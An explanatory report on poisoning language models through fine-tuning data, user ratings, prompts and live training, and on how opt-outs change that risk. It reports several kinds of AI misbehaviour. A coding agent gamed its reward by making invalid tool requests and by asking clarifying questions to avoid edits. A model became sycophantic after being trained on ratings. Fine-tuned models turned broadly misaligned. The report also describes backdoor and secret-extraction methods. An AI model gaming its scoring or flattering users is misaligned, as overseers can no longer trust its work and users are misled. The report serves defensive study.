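In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code, without being asked to and without warning the user. Afterwards the model misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter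 Qwen coding model.

The original study included two controls, which *Follow the Gradient* (2026) also describes. Models trained on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure answers when users had requested them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The insecure code alone therefore couldn't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request mattered because it gave the assistant an innocent reason to write such code.

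Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and looked for its cause inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern of internal activity that normally appears when the model reads quotations from nasty characters. Strengthening the pattern made the original model give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Acting like a malicious character makes the model more likely to write unrequested insecure code, which lowers the training penalty, but the model also picks up the character's other habits.

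Others favour different explanations, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as open. It also lists many other kinds of data that produce the effect, including bad advice in several fields. Conversely, *SoK* (2025), a study of security in AI coding tools, found that versions of Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote less secure code after being fine-tuned on text that wasn't code, even though the code worked as well as before.

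The teaching control now looks less reassuring. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1, also of undisclosed size, and again saw almost no misbehaviour on the usual test questions. But when they worded the questions like the teaching requests, 7.1% of individual answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%. So giving a legitimate reason for the insecure code can hide the misalignment without entirely removing it.

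### Diluting and reversing the effect

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with different proportions of secure and insecure code. Mild misalignment appeared by the time 75% of the code was insecure, while 25% was enough for bad health advice. They caution that smaller amounts could still do harm. When only 5% of the code was insecure, the internal pattern was already stronger, although the model's answers still looked normal.

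Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with helpful chat. On ordinary questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in every mix with up to 90% insecure code. When they told it to format its answers like Python code, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code in the mix, and some misalignment appeared even at 5%.

The two studies used different tests, but differences in the rest of the training data may also explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues' mixes included secure code, which taught the model that writing code doesn't require bad behaviour. In the mixes with chat, every coding example was insecure, even where insecure code made up 5% of the whole dataset, so code-like text reliably marked the bad examples.

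The effect is fairly easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues brought a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal with 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of helpful chat, but GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the prompt resembled code. A developer who tests only with ordinary questions could miss the remaining misalignment.

### Sharing imperfect code

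Someone who allows training on imperfect code is very unlikely to cause anything like this. Even 5% of Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples is about 105,000 examples, far more than one honest user would supply. Real sessions also mix good code with bad, and sometimes include a correction that shows how to fix a flaw.

Mistakes from many users do add up, and scanners flag around 5% of public Python functions. That share sounds similar to the smallest mix that Dubiński and colleagues tested, but here the other 95% is also code, most of it unremarkable, so writing code is a poor cue for the model to misbehave. The likelier result is that the model writes somewhat more flawed code than it would have after training on cleaner data, as Improta and colleagues measured. One user's opt-out would barely change that, but a developer can scan contributed code before training on it.

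Subjects with few contributors are again the exception. If the 40 users of an obscure library all copied the same insecure example from its documentation, the invented assistant would probably repeat the flaw to the next user. Correcting the documentation would do more good than opting out, because it would also help people who never use an assistant. Users also have reason to be careful with code that contains a flaw they know about but haven't fixed, because a leak of the stored training data could reveal it to attackers.

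Companies that fine-tune a model on their own code run a greater risk, because their datasets are smaller and may contain the same bad coding habits throughout. Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritize checking the data used near the end of training.

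## Judging the risk from ratings and conversations

The experiments in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) cast doubt on three reasons for thinking that chatbot ratings are a weak way to attack a model, although the most alarming results come from conditions that a real attacker would struggle to create. The first reason is that a user who clicks thumbs-up can only approve something the model has already written, while someone who publishes poisoned web pages or code chooses every word. The paper gives two more reasons why developers have considered ratings safe. Honest raters should outnumber malicious ones, and earlier research found that preference tuning mostly changes a model's tone and style, not its knowledge.

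### How a rating changes a model

Hilel and colleagues trained their language model directly on ratings, without a reward model, using a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). Direct preference optimization needs two replies to compare, but KTO can learn from a single reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which is what chatbot users usually supply. For each rated reply, the training program computes a penalty:

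penalty = 1 − σ(*f* × β × (*r* − *z*))

Here *f* is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The term *r* is log(*p* / *p*₀), where *p*₀ is the probability the model gave the reply before this training and *p* is the probability it gives now. The term *z* measures how far the model has drifted overall, and β sets how strongly the penalty responds to changes. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is 0.5.

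At the start, *r* and *z* are both 0, so the penalty is 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1, as in the experiments, and an update doubles the probability of a reply. If we ignore *z*, the penalty falls to 0.483 if the user liked the reply and rises to 0.517 if the user disliked it. Training lowers the penalty, so it favours replies the user liked, whether or not they are true.

### Why an uncertain model is easiest to move

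Suppose an attacker wants a model to tell everyone something false. They can't reward a reply the model never writes, so they use a prompt that sometimes produces the false statement and otherwise produces a true one. They then give the false statement a thumbs-up, or the true one a thumbs-down. If the developer trains on these ratings, the model may start to favour the false statement when other people ask ordinary questions.

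The attack works best when the model is about equally likely to produce either statement. If it produces the false statement with probability *p*, the attacker can reward that statement in a fraction *p* of attempts. Each thumbs-up moves the model by an amount roughly proportional to 1 − *p*, as in ordinary training. The average movement per attempt is therefore roughly proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*). This product is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01 or 0.99.

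The attacker's prompt makes the model uncertain about the subject, so it doesn't have to be uncertain beforehand. The attack depends on the change in the model carrying over to conversations without that prompt.

### What ratings alone achieved

Hilel and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Of the 2,000 items in their basic training set, 10% were poisoned and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated replies. To see how much preference tuning could teach at best, they first let the attacker write finished items and put them straight into the training set. They then limited the attacker to prompting and rating.

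| What the attacker could do | Planted content | Multiple-choice success | Same test without poison | Open-ended success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write training items | Invented animals | 97% | 5% | 93% |
| Prompt and rate | Invented animals | 51–65% | 5% | Failed at the usual quantities |
| Prompt and rate | Fake financial news | 73–87% | About 34% | Failed at the usual quantities |
| Prompt and rate | Insecure code | 53% | 0–3% | 60% |

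The fake news figures are for 250 to 1,000 poisoned ratings. The insecure code skipped a security check when connecting to a financial service, which could let someone intercept the data. According to the paper, a few hundred malicious ratings are enough to make a model write insecure code, but the 53% result came from an experiment that used 2,000, or 40% of a larger training set of 5,000 items.

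The multiple-choice test compares the probabilities the model gives to a true statement and a false one, and counts a success if the false one is higher. The open-ended test is closer to what a user would see, because the model writes its own answer and GPT-4o judges whether the poison influenced it. On this test, the attacker who could only prompt and rate mostly failed to plant false facts. Even a run with 5,000 poisoned items out of 10,000 had a success rate of only 16%.

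Insecure code was the exception. It may have been easier to learn because the model could already write the flaw and only had to do so more often, whereas the invented animals were new to it. A developer wouldn't notice the change from routine tests, since the poisoned models scored about as well as before on a short test of general knowledge.

When the researchers replaced KTO with direct preference optimization, the success rate fell to at most 11%. They conclude that the weakness isn't specific to one method, but such a large drop suggests that a developer's choice of method matters a lot.

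*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between what models prefer and what they write. Its attacker wrote 10% of the pairs used for direct preference optimization, to give models with 2.8 billion and 7 billion parameters a negative attitude toward AI. Both models learned to prefer the poisoned reply in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts. This may be because the method rewards a larger difference in likelihood between the two replies, which training can produce by making the rejected reply less likely without making the preferred one likely.

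Direct preference optimization isn't safe in general, though. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), attacker-written pairs made up 8% of the training data for a 2-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. On one task, the model gave the attacker's answer about 80% of the time. On two of the three tasks, the effect was strong after two passes through the data and remained strong through the fifth.

### Could an attacker supply 10% of the ratings?

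One person could submit 200 ratings in a few days, but supplying 10% of a large company's rating data is much harder. If each of the hypothetical assistant's million users rated one reply, an attacker would need to add about 111,000 ratings to reach 10%. If the developer instead trained on 2,000 of those ratings chosen at random, the sample would include, on average, fewer than one of an attacker's 200 ratings.

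But the number of poisoned items may matter more than their share, as in the web and fine-tuning experiments. Hilel and colleagues tested this with four fake news stories, training 240 models for each combination of poisoned and ordinary ratings. With 1,000 poisoned ratings, models chose the fake news 85% of the time when there were 2,000 ordinary ratings and 73% when there were 10,000. Without poison, the rates were 27% and 32%. Five times as much ordinary data therefore reduced the poison's effect by only about 30%, from 58 percentage points to 41.

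Ratings from real users might dilute poison more than these did. Zephyr had already trained on UltraFeedback, so it had little new to learn from the ordinary items. Fresh ratings would change the model in other ways, and some might contradict the planted claim. The largest training set in this comparison also had only 11,000 items, far fewer than a major chatbot's developer could collect.

A more realistic target is a small company that tunes an open model on a few thousand ratings from its own customers. One determined person could plausibly supply several percent of that data unless the company limits each account's contributions. The researchers acknowledge that large companies may already have unpublished filters that stop the attack. They also tested only one model and a handful of planted claims.

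### When the attacker writes the examples

Most earlier studies gave the attacker more control. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a developer fine-tunes on examples submitted by outsiders, including a few written by an attacker. The attacker tries to make the model treat any text containing a chosen phrase as positive, even an insult or a bad review.

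The researchers fine-tuned models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on roughly 5,000 examples from ten tasks, going through the data ten times. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the data, the 3-billion-parameter model misjudged 92.8% of negative texts that contained the trigger phrase, with one attempt at each text. These texts came from 13 tasks that weren't in the training data, so the poisoning also affected tasks the model hadn't been trained on.

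The 92.8% result came from examples with the wrong labels, which a careful reviewer could catch. When every poisoned example had a correct label, the result was still 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400. Checking that each answer is right therefore isn't enough, because an attacker can also influence a model by choosing which correct examples to submit.

Wan and colleagues tried removing the examples that a partly trained model found hardest to predict. Discarding the hardest 6.3% of the training set removed half of the poisoned examples. After retraining, the attack's success rate fell from 92.8% to 35.2%, and accuracy on ordinary examples fell by 3.0%. But how well this worked depended heavily on when they measured difficulty. The poisoned examples still stood out after two passes through the data, but by six the model had learned them, and removing half would have meant discarding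 53.2% of the training set.

Stopping training early helped for the same reason. After two passes instead of ten, the attack succeeded 21.4% of the time, but ordinary accuracy was 4.5% lower. A developer who doesn't know whether there is an attack would have to decide whether the protection is worth the lost accuracy.

Larger models were easier to poison in this test. In another test, where the trigger phrase made the model fail at tasks such as translation and summarizing, the 11-billion-parameter model lost fewer points on average (25.0) than the 770-million-parameter model (36.9). The effect of size may therefore depend on the planted behaviour, as it seemed to in the experiments on web text.

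### Poisoning a reward model

Poisoned preference data can also affect a language model through a reward model. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who controlled 1% to 5% of the preference pairs. The attacker's preferred replies mentioned a particular company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, positively or negatively. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the pairs and fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter language model on the preferred replies. The language model then generated 32 replies to each prompt, and the researchers trained it on the replies that the reward model scored highest. They repeated this process three times.

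Each round could amplify the poison, because the reward model picked replies that mentioned the target and the language model then mentioned it more often in the next round. The attack counted as successful if the share of prompts whose top-ranked reply mentioned the target rose over the rounds and reached at least 10%. It succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of target, attitude and dataset. In 10 of the 12 positive combinations, at least 95% of the top-ranked replies praised the target. A real developer would soon notice a chatbot that brought up the same company whatever the question, so a more selective attack would be more dangerous.

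Baumgärtner and colleagues found the poison hard to filter because it closely resembled the ordinary replies. Using separate data sources for the language model and the reward model was a better defence. A clean reward model seldom selected the planted replies until they made up most of what the language model generated.

Their results also help explain why an attacker who can only rate replies has a harder job. Training can't select a reply that the model never produces, and the researchers think that poisoning only the reward model would probably work only when the clean language model already mentioned the target in more than 5.3% of its replies. *RLHFPoison*, an earlier paper by Wang, Wu and colleagues, studied an annotator who changes only the rankings. According to Baumgärtner and colleagues, that attack made models write longer replies. This is a modest goal, but any model already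 writes replies of different lengths, so there are always longer ones to reward.

Some ratings come from outside AI products. The preferences in one of the two datasets in *Best-of-Venom* came from Reddit votes, so an attacker could influence a dataset like that without using a chatbot.

### Attacks through prompts alone

A developer can also collect users' prompts, have the model answer them during training, and use a reward model to score the answers. Users then supply only the prompts. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* that these prompts can still poison the model. They looked for prompts whose answers were toxic but received a high score from the reward model. Training on those answers made the model more toxic when a chosen name appeared.

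With 1% of the prompts poisoned, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 became between 26.5% and 226.9% more toxic when the name was present, depending on how the researchers made the prompts. In the strongest case, a classifier's average toxicity score rose from 0.078 without the name to 0.254 with it. The percentage increase is large partly because the starting score was low.

Chen and colleagues estimate that two to ten attackers could supply 1% of the prompts in a training set of 4,000 to 20,000, which is 40 to 200 prompts. They base this on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT whose users contributed about 38 prompts each. The estimate assumes that the developer selects all of the attackers' prompts, and attacking a product with millions of users would take far more people.

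The reward models may also have been easier to exploit than a commercial developer's. They were small, publicly available classifiers that scored text for toxicity or positive sentiment, and the test prompts were toxic comments. The paper's suggestion that such attacks are "potentially inevitable" wherever developers train on users' prompts goes well beyond this evidence. The experiments do show that the risk remains even when users don't supply the replies or ratings.

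### What happened to Tay

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016, is the best-known case of users deliberately corrupting a product that was supposed to learn from them. Tay's website said the bot got smarter the more people chatted with it, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Tay soon began posting racist and otherwise offensive messages. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

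There is good evidence that people attacked Microsoft's chatbot Tay on purpose. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users who exploited a vulnerability. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025) quotes the apology at length. Microsoft had filtered and tested Tay before launch.

The evidence that the attack changed Tay's underlying model is much weaker. PCWorld reported that Microsoft didn't explain how the attack worked, and that many people believed Tay learned phrases that users told it to repeat. A chatbot can repeat a phrase on request without any training, so some of the offensive tweets may not reflect any change to the model. The incident is good evidence that people will try to corrupt a public chatbot, but it does little to show that they can poison its training data.

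### When honest ratings do harm

Ratings can also damage a model when nobody intends harm. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes the model's sycophancy to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, such as better use of memory and newer data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

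The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day. It now says that concerns about behaviour can block a launch even when the metrics are good.

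User trials are a poor check on this kind of failure because they rely on the same preferences that caused it. If people like flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more and get higher ratings in a trial.

Other developers have found similar biases. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a commercial chatbot, reports that people often click thumbs-up when the chatbot thanks them or says goodbye at the end of a conversation, but seldom for a useful clarifying question earlier on. The team judged models trained to predict these clicks unsuitable as a direct training target, and used them only as one of several scores for ranking possible replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) found that predicted "Love" reactions closely tracked real ones across ten model updates (correlation 0.95), but warns that optimizing for these reactions alone would mainly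 reward a positive tone.

Adding more raters doesn't average out errors like these. An attacker could exploit this, because malicious ratings that favour agreeable replies would look much like everyone else's.

### Training on live use

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, learns from what programmers do, so they don't have to rate anything. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as someone types, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of

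0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15

If a suggestion has a 10% chance of being accepted, its expected reward is −0.15, so the model does better by making no suggestion. The break-even point is 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate in relative terms.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor uses live training for its coding agent, Composer. Cursor says it collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it, and can release a new version every five hours. In a trial with users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

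Composer also learned two unintended ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading a file, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

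Both problems came from how Cursor scored sessions, not from malicious users. But accepting an edit works like a thumbs-up, so an attacker could in principle reward bad code by accepting it and continuing to work with it.

### What a short training cycle changes

Fast updates give an attacker quick feedback. If a model changes only every few months, an attacker might wait that long to learn whether an attempt to poison it worked, and the company might have changed much else by then. With a five-hour cycle, the attacker could test the new model the same day, adjust the attack and try again. A small success could also make the next attempt easier, because the model would produce the planted behaviour more often and the attacker would have more chances to reward it. The repeated rounds in *Best-of-Venom* amplified poison in this way, although the reward model was also poisoned.

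The volume of data dilutes an attacker's contribution. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of its Tab model and gather data for the next, and the model handles at least 25 million requests in that time. An attacker who made 1,000 of them would account for no more than 0.004%. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer's training signal is so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress. This should also make it harder for the model to learn from a few malicious sessions. Neither company post reports a test of deliberate poisoning, so this protection is plausible but unmeasured.

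A short cycle helps the defender most when the bad behaviour is easy to see. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are hard to fool, and that each trick the model learns becomes a bug report. If a new version suddenly gets worse, the company can restore one from a few hours earlier and investigate only a small batch of data. OpenAI took about two days to recognise GPT-4o's sycophancy, even though ordinary users could see it.

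A backdoor wouldn't produce those bug reports if its trigger rarely appeared in honest users' work. Frequent releases leave less time for testing, and a five-hour cycle can produce more than 30 versions in a week. If each is only slightly worse than the last, comparing consecutive versions may never reveal a problem. A developer who trains this way should also compare each new version with a fixed one from weeks earlier, and keep older versions long enough to go back to one that predates the attack.

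## Working out what opt-outs do to the risk of poisoning

Opt-outs remove honest people's data but leave an attacker's data in place. Take the invented assistant again, with a million users who contribute ten sessions each and an attacker who adds 250 poisoned items. If half the honest users opt out, about 5 million sessions remain:

before: 250 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0025%

after: 250 ÷ 5,000,000 = 0.005%

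If a fraction *q* of honest users opt out, the poison share grows by a factor of about 1 / (1 − *q*). A 50% opt-out rate roughly doubles the share and a 90% rate raises it about tenfold, but the poison count stays at 250 in both cases.

These opt-outs help an attacker whose success depends on the poisoned share of the training data, but barely help one whose success depends on the number of poisoned examples. Researchers have measured which of the two matters for several kinds of attack by varying the amount of clean data. They didn't remove the data of people who had opted out, so any conclusion about opt-outs is an inference.

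### Count and share in each channel

For simple backdoors, the number of poisoned examples matters most. Souly and colleagues found this in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and in fine-tuning a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. *SilentCall* reports that the number of poisoned examples determined whether a model learned to make a hidden tool call, but not how reliably the backdoor worked once learned.

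The same seems to be true of attacks that expose other people's data. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, added 100 poisoned records to sets of mathematics and coding questions, which made the fine-tuned models more likely to reveal questions from other contributors. Halving the training data from 10,000 to 5,000 records, as a 50% opt-out would, gave the attacker no advantage. The share of questions revealed almost word for word fell from 7.5% to 6.5% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 6.3% to 6.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

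Ratings fall in between. In Hilel and colleagues' tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, five times as many honest ratings weakened the attack by only about 30%. If 80% of the honest raters had opted out, the attack would have been about 40% stronger.

The poisoned share of the training data matters most to someone who just wants to make a model worse. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* gives a formula in which the damage grows with the share to the power *a*, so doubling the share multiplies the damage by 2^*a*. The simplest theory gives *a* = 2, or four times the damage, because a well-trained model is near a minimum of its training penalty, where a small push raises the penalty by roughly the square of the distance. But the exponents in the paper's training runs weren't whole numbers. Those runs also used larger poison shares than most backdoor studies, so the formula may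 not hold at 0.005%.

| Attack | What researchers measured | Inferred effect of a 50% opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Simple backdoor in public text | Count decides, in models of up to 13 billion parameters | Almost none |
| Backdoor in fine-tuning examples | Count decides, in models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters and in GPT-3.5 Turbo (size undisclosed) | Almost none |
| Exposing other contributors' questions | Count decides, in models of 7 billion and 8 billion parameters | Almost none |
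| False claims planted through ratings | Count and share both matter, in a 7-billion-parameter model | Somewhat stronger attack |
| General damage from corrupted text | Share decides, in models including one of 774 million parameters | Damage grows by a factor of 2^*a* |
| Insecure code suggestions | The results in the section on code don't separate the two | Unclear |
| Live training on accepted edits | Cursor's posts report no poisoning test | Unknown |

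If the developer trains on a fixed number of sessions, opt-outs make poisoning easier even when only the count of poisoned items matters, not their share. Suppose the developer picks 100,000 sessions at random from the pool. On average, it would pick 2.5 of the attacker's 250 items before the opt-outs and 5 afterwards. To get 250 items into the training set, the attacker would have to submit about 25,000 before the opt-outs but only 12,500 afterwards. If the developer instead uses every eligible session, opt-outs don't change the number of poisoned items in the training set.

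Opt-outs could also matter more when honest data contradicts the poison, as it would for a false claim about an obscure library. If the library's 40 users contribute 400 honest sessions, the attacker's 250 items make up 38% of the data about it. If half those users opt out, the share rises to 56%. A made-up trigger word never appears in honest sessions, so removing them doesn't remove any counterexamples. This reasoning is an inference from how training works, and the experiments above didn't test it.

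A smaller pool can also help the defender. If opt-outs halve the pool, the same reviewers can check twice the fraction of it, and anything unusual is easier to spot among fewer honest sessions. Clean data also helps keep a backdoor hidden, as in *SilentCall*, so losing too much of it could make an attack on a small company easier to detect.

### Who remains after the opt-outs

The calculations so far assume that honest people who opt out are just like those who stay. If they differ, opt-outs will also change the quality of the data.

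OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub exclude business customers' data from training by default, which leaves data from individual accounts, many of them free. Opening a free account is much cheaper than setting up a business contract, so the remaining pool of accounts is probably easier to fill with fake ones. Outsiders can't check this from what the companies publish.

There is little evidence on how individuals who opt out differ from others. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) screened a broadly representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in mid-2024 and surveyed 906 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 14.1% knew they could opt out of training, and 76.5% weren't sure. If everyone who knew had opted out, the attacker's share in the example would have risen only from 0.0025% to 0.0029%. Awareness may have grown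 since, especially as Anthropic made existing users choose a setting in 2025.

The survey found that more than a quarter of regular users had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused to, usually out of curiosity, for fun or to find information. A developer therefore can't assume that every odd or adversarial conversation comes from an attacker. The survey didn't compare people who opted out with those who didn't.

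In a small experiment described in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), four participants opted out, and three of them saw it as an easy way to protect their information. One participant stayed in because they had already removed most of the sensitive details. Another planned to opt out but changed their mind after reading the description of the setting. These few cases don't suggest that people who stay in are careless, or that either group would contribute better data.

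The clearest evidence of selection comes from websites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites that have a robots.txt file, and found that 60.0% of the reputable sites and 9.1% of the misinformation sites completely block at least one AI crawler. If a collection had 100 reputable sites and 10 misinformation sites, and all of those blocks applied to one crawler that obeyed them, about 40 reputable sites and 9 misinformation sites would remain. Misinformation sites would rise from 9% of the collection to 18%. The real change for any one crawler would be smaller, because many sites block only some crawlers and developers also filter pages for quality.

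We can't infer much about chatbot users from this. News publishers block crawlers to protect their business, while a chatbot user may opt out because their conversations contain medical details. Chat opt-outs could even improve the remaining data by removing more secrets than useful examples.

### When privacy hides an attack

Privacy measures can make poison harder to trace. Besides de-linking ratings from user IDs, Anthropic doesn't combine them with the rater's other conversations.

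Suppose an attacker submits ten malicious ratings from each of 25 accounts. If the ratings carry account IDs, a developer might notice that these accounts rate little except answers about one product. Without the IDs, the developer has 250 unconnected ratings, and a reviewer who finds a malicious one can't look up the other nine from the same account.

Early deletion can cause a similar problem. A backdoor may go unnoticed for months, and by then the company may have deleted the account records and original chats that would show where the poison came from. Keeping everything for years would help investigators, but it would also expose honest users to leaks like the one that affected ChatGPT images.

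A developer could replace each user ID with a random code, known as a pseudonym, and store the key separately. The training team could then see that ten ratings came from one contributor without learning who that was. Or the developer could compare accounts and remove suspicious groups before deleting the IDs. Anthropic's help page doesn't say whether the company does either, so it may still be able to trace an attack after de-linking.

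Both solutions have weaknesses. A pseudonym connects a person's contributions, so one conversation that mentions their name could identify them in all the others. Changing pseudonyms regularly reduces that risk but helps an attacker who works slowly. Fake accounts also get separate pseudonyms, so the developer needs other clues to connect them, such as their creation dates. Checking contributions before de-linking them avoids keeping a long-term record, but the developer has to know what to look for at the time.

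Federated learning makes the conflict harder to resolve. Each person's device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the developer only the changes to the parameters, called an update. Secure aggregation also hides the individual updates, so the developer sees only their total.

Suppose two devices have updates of 2 and 3 for some parameter. They agree on a secret number, 50, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The server receives 52 and −47, which add up to 5, but it can't recover either update. If the first device is malicious and uses 200 instead of 2, the total is 203. The server can detect that something is wrong but can't identify which device is responsible.

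In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) make a related criticism of cryptographic methods that let several parties train a model together without showing each other their data. A malicious party can follow every step of the protocol and still choose harmful data, and hiding the data does not prevent this. A protocol can require each device to prove that its hidden update is below a size limit, but small malicious updates would still pass.

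An attacker's share of the data also matters in the usual form of federated learning, because the server weights each device's update by its fraction of the total data. If 100 devices hold equal amounts of data, one attacker has a weight of 1%. If about half the honest devices leave, the attacker's weight rises to about 2%. Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, tested attacks in this setting and found that a single malicious participant could recover up to 100% of the targeted secrets from language models. That attacker controlled how its device trained, which an ordinary chatbot user can't do.

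### What an opt-out protects

An opt-out keeps the data it covers out of future training, so later models can't memorise that data unless it enters the training data another way. It doesn't protect the user from a poisoned model. If an attacker has taught a coding assistant to suggest flawed code, a programmer who has opted out gets the same suggestion as everyone else.

Opting out also doesn't prevent a poisoned model from leaking text during use, as in the prompt-repeating attack by Zhang and colleagues. That attack exposes private text from the current conversation, whether or not the company later trains on it. The attacker would still need to get the trigger into the victim's conversation and see the output. To avoid this kind of leak, a user has to keep the secret out of the conversation.

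Opting out helps most against poisoning that exposes other contributors' data. The attacker adds data to a training set and later queries the trained model to learn what other people contributed.

### How poison can expose someone else's data

Tramèr and colleagues explain the idea with a simple classifier that labels an item by a vote among the most similar training examples. An attacker can add examples that leave the vote so close that one particular person's record decides it. The classifier's answer then reveals whether that record was in the training data. The attacker wants to make the model behave as differently as possible depending on whether the record is there.

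Poisoning also helped attackers against neural networks, though the results were less clean. Tramèr and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text that contained a secret six-digit number. An attacker who could query the model needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find the number without poisoning, but only 230 with 64 poisoned sentences. Someone guessing blindly would need about 500,000.

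In tests on image classifiers, poisoning reduced privacy most for the examples that had been safest. Most people's data is normally hard to detect in a training set because it resembles everyone else's, and poisoning removed much of that protection. Users therefore can't assume that unremarkable data is safe.

Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Teach LLMs to Phish*, studied a company that fine-tunes a model on employees' emails. They poisoned the data with harmless-looking sentences containing made-up numbers, which taught the model to memorise numbers in similar places. With 50 poisoned sentences, a 2.8-billion-parameter model revealed a complete 12-digit secret in about 10% of training runs, compared with none without poison.

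In those runs, the secret appeared twice in the training data. With 100 poisoned sentences, the attack recovered 21-digit secrets nearly 20% of the time if they appeared twice, but at most 1% of the time if they appeared once. An access key that a coding agent reads in every session could appear far more often. Larger models also leaked more in tests of models with 1.4 billion to 6.9 billion parameters.

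The tests favored the attacker, who usually knew the text just before the secret and could try to extract the secret at every training step. But Panda and colleagues found that the attack worked even better without the exact wording, when the attacker tried many altered versions of that text and took the most common answer.

Al Mamun and colleagues designed a more targeted attack. The attacker knows the layout of a record, such as a form with a field for a card number, and contributes decoy records with wrong values. The decoys raise the training penalty for the wrong values while the victim's real record lowers it for the right one, so the model learns the real value as an isolated exception. An attacker who could only contribute data recovered up to 86% of the secrets from language models. However, the attacker needed a model with the same architecture as the one under attack to build the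 decoys.

They also tested differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. It stopped the poisoned models from writing out the secrets, but the attackers could still recover them by using the model to score possible values and looking for one that stood out from its neighbours.

This seems to contradict Tramèr and colleagues, who point out that differential privacy's guarantee also holds for poisoned datasets. But the strength of that guarantee depends on how much noise the developer adds during training. Al Mamun and colleagues' attack succeeded at noise levels that kept the model useful, and they found that stopping it took enough noise to damage the model significantly. Their second method also needs the model's penalty for each possible value, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

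Furukawa and Oprea's experiments most closely resemble an assistant that learns from its users. The attacker used poison to train a model to respond to the name of a topic with a question about it. After training, the attacker prompted the model with a long list of topics and collected its questions, some of which had come from other contributors. The table shows the share of other people's mathematics questions that the attacker recovered almost word for word, with poison making up about 2% of the data and an average of 100 attempts per topic.

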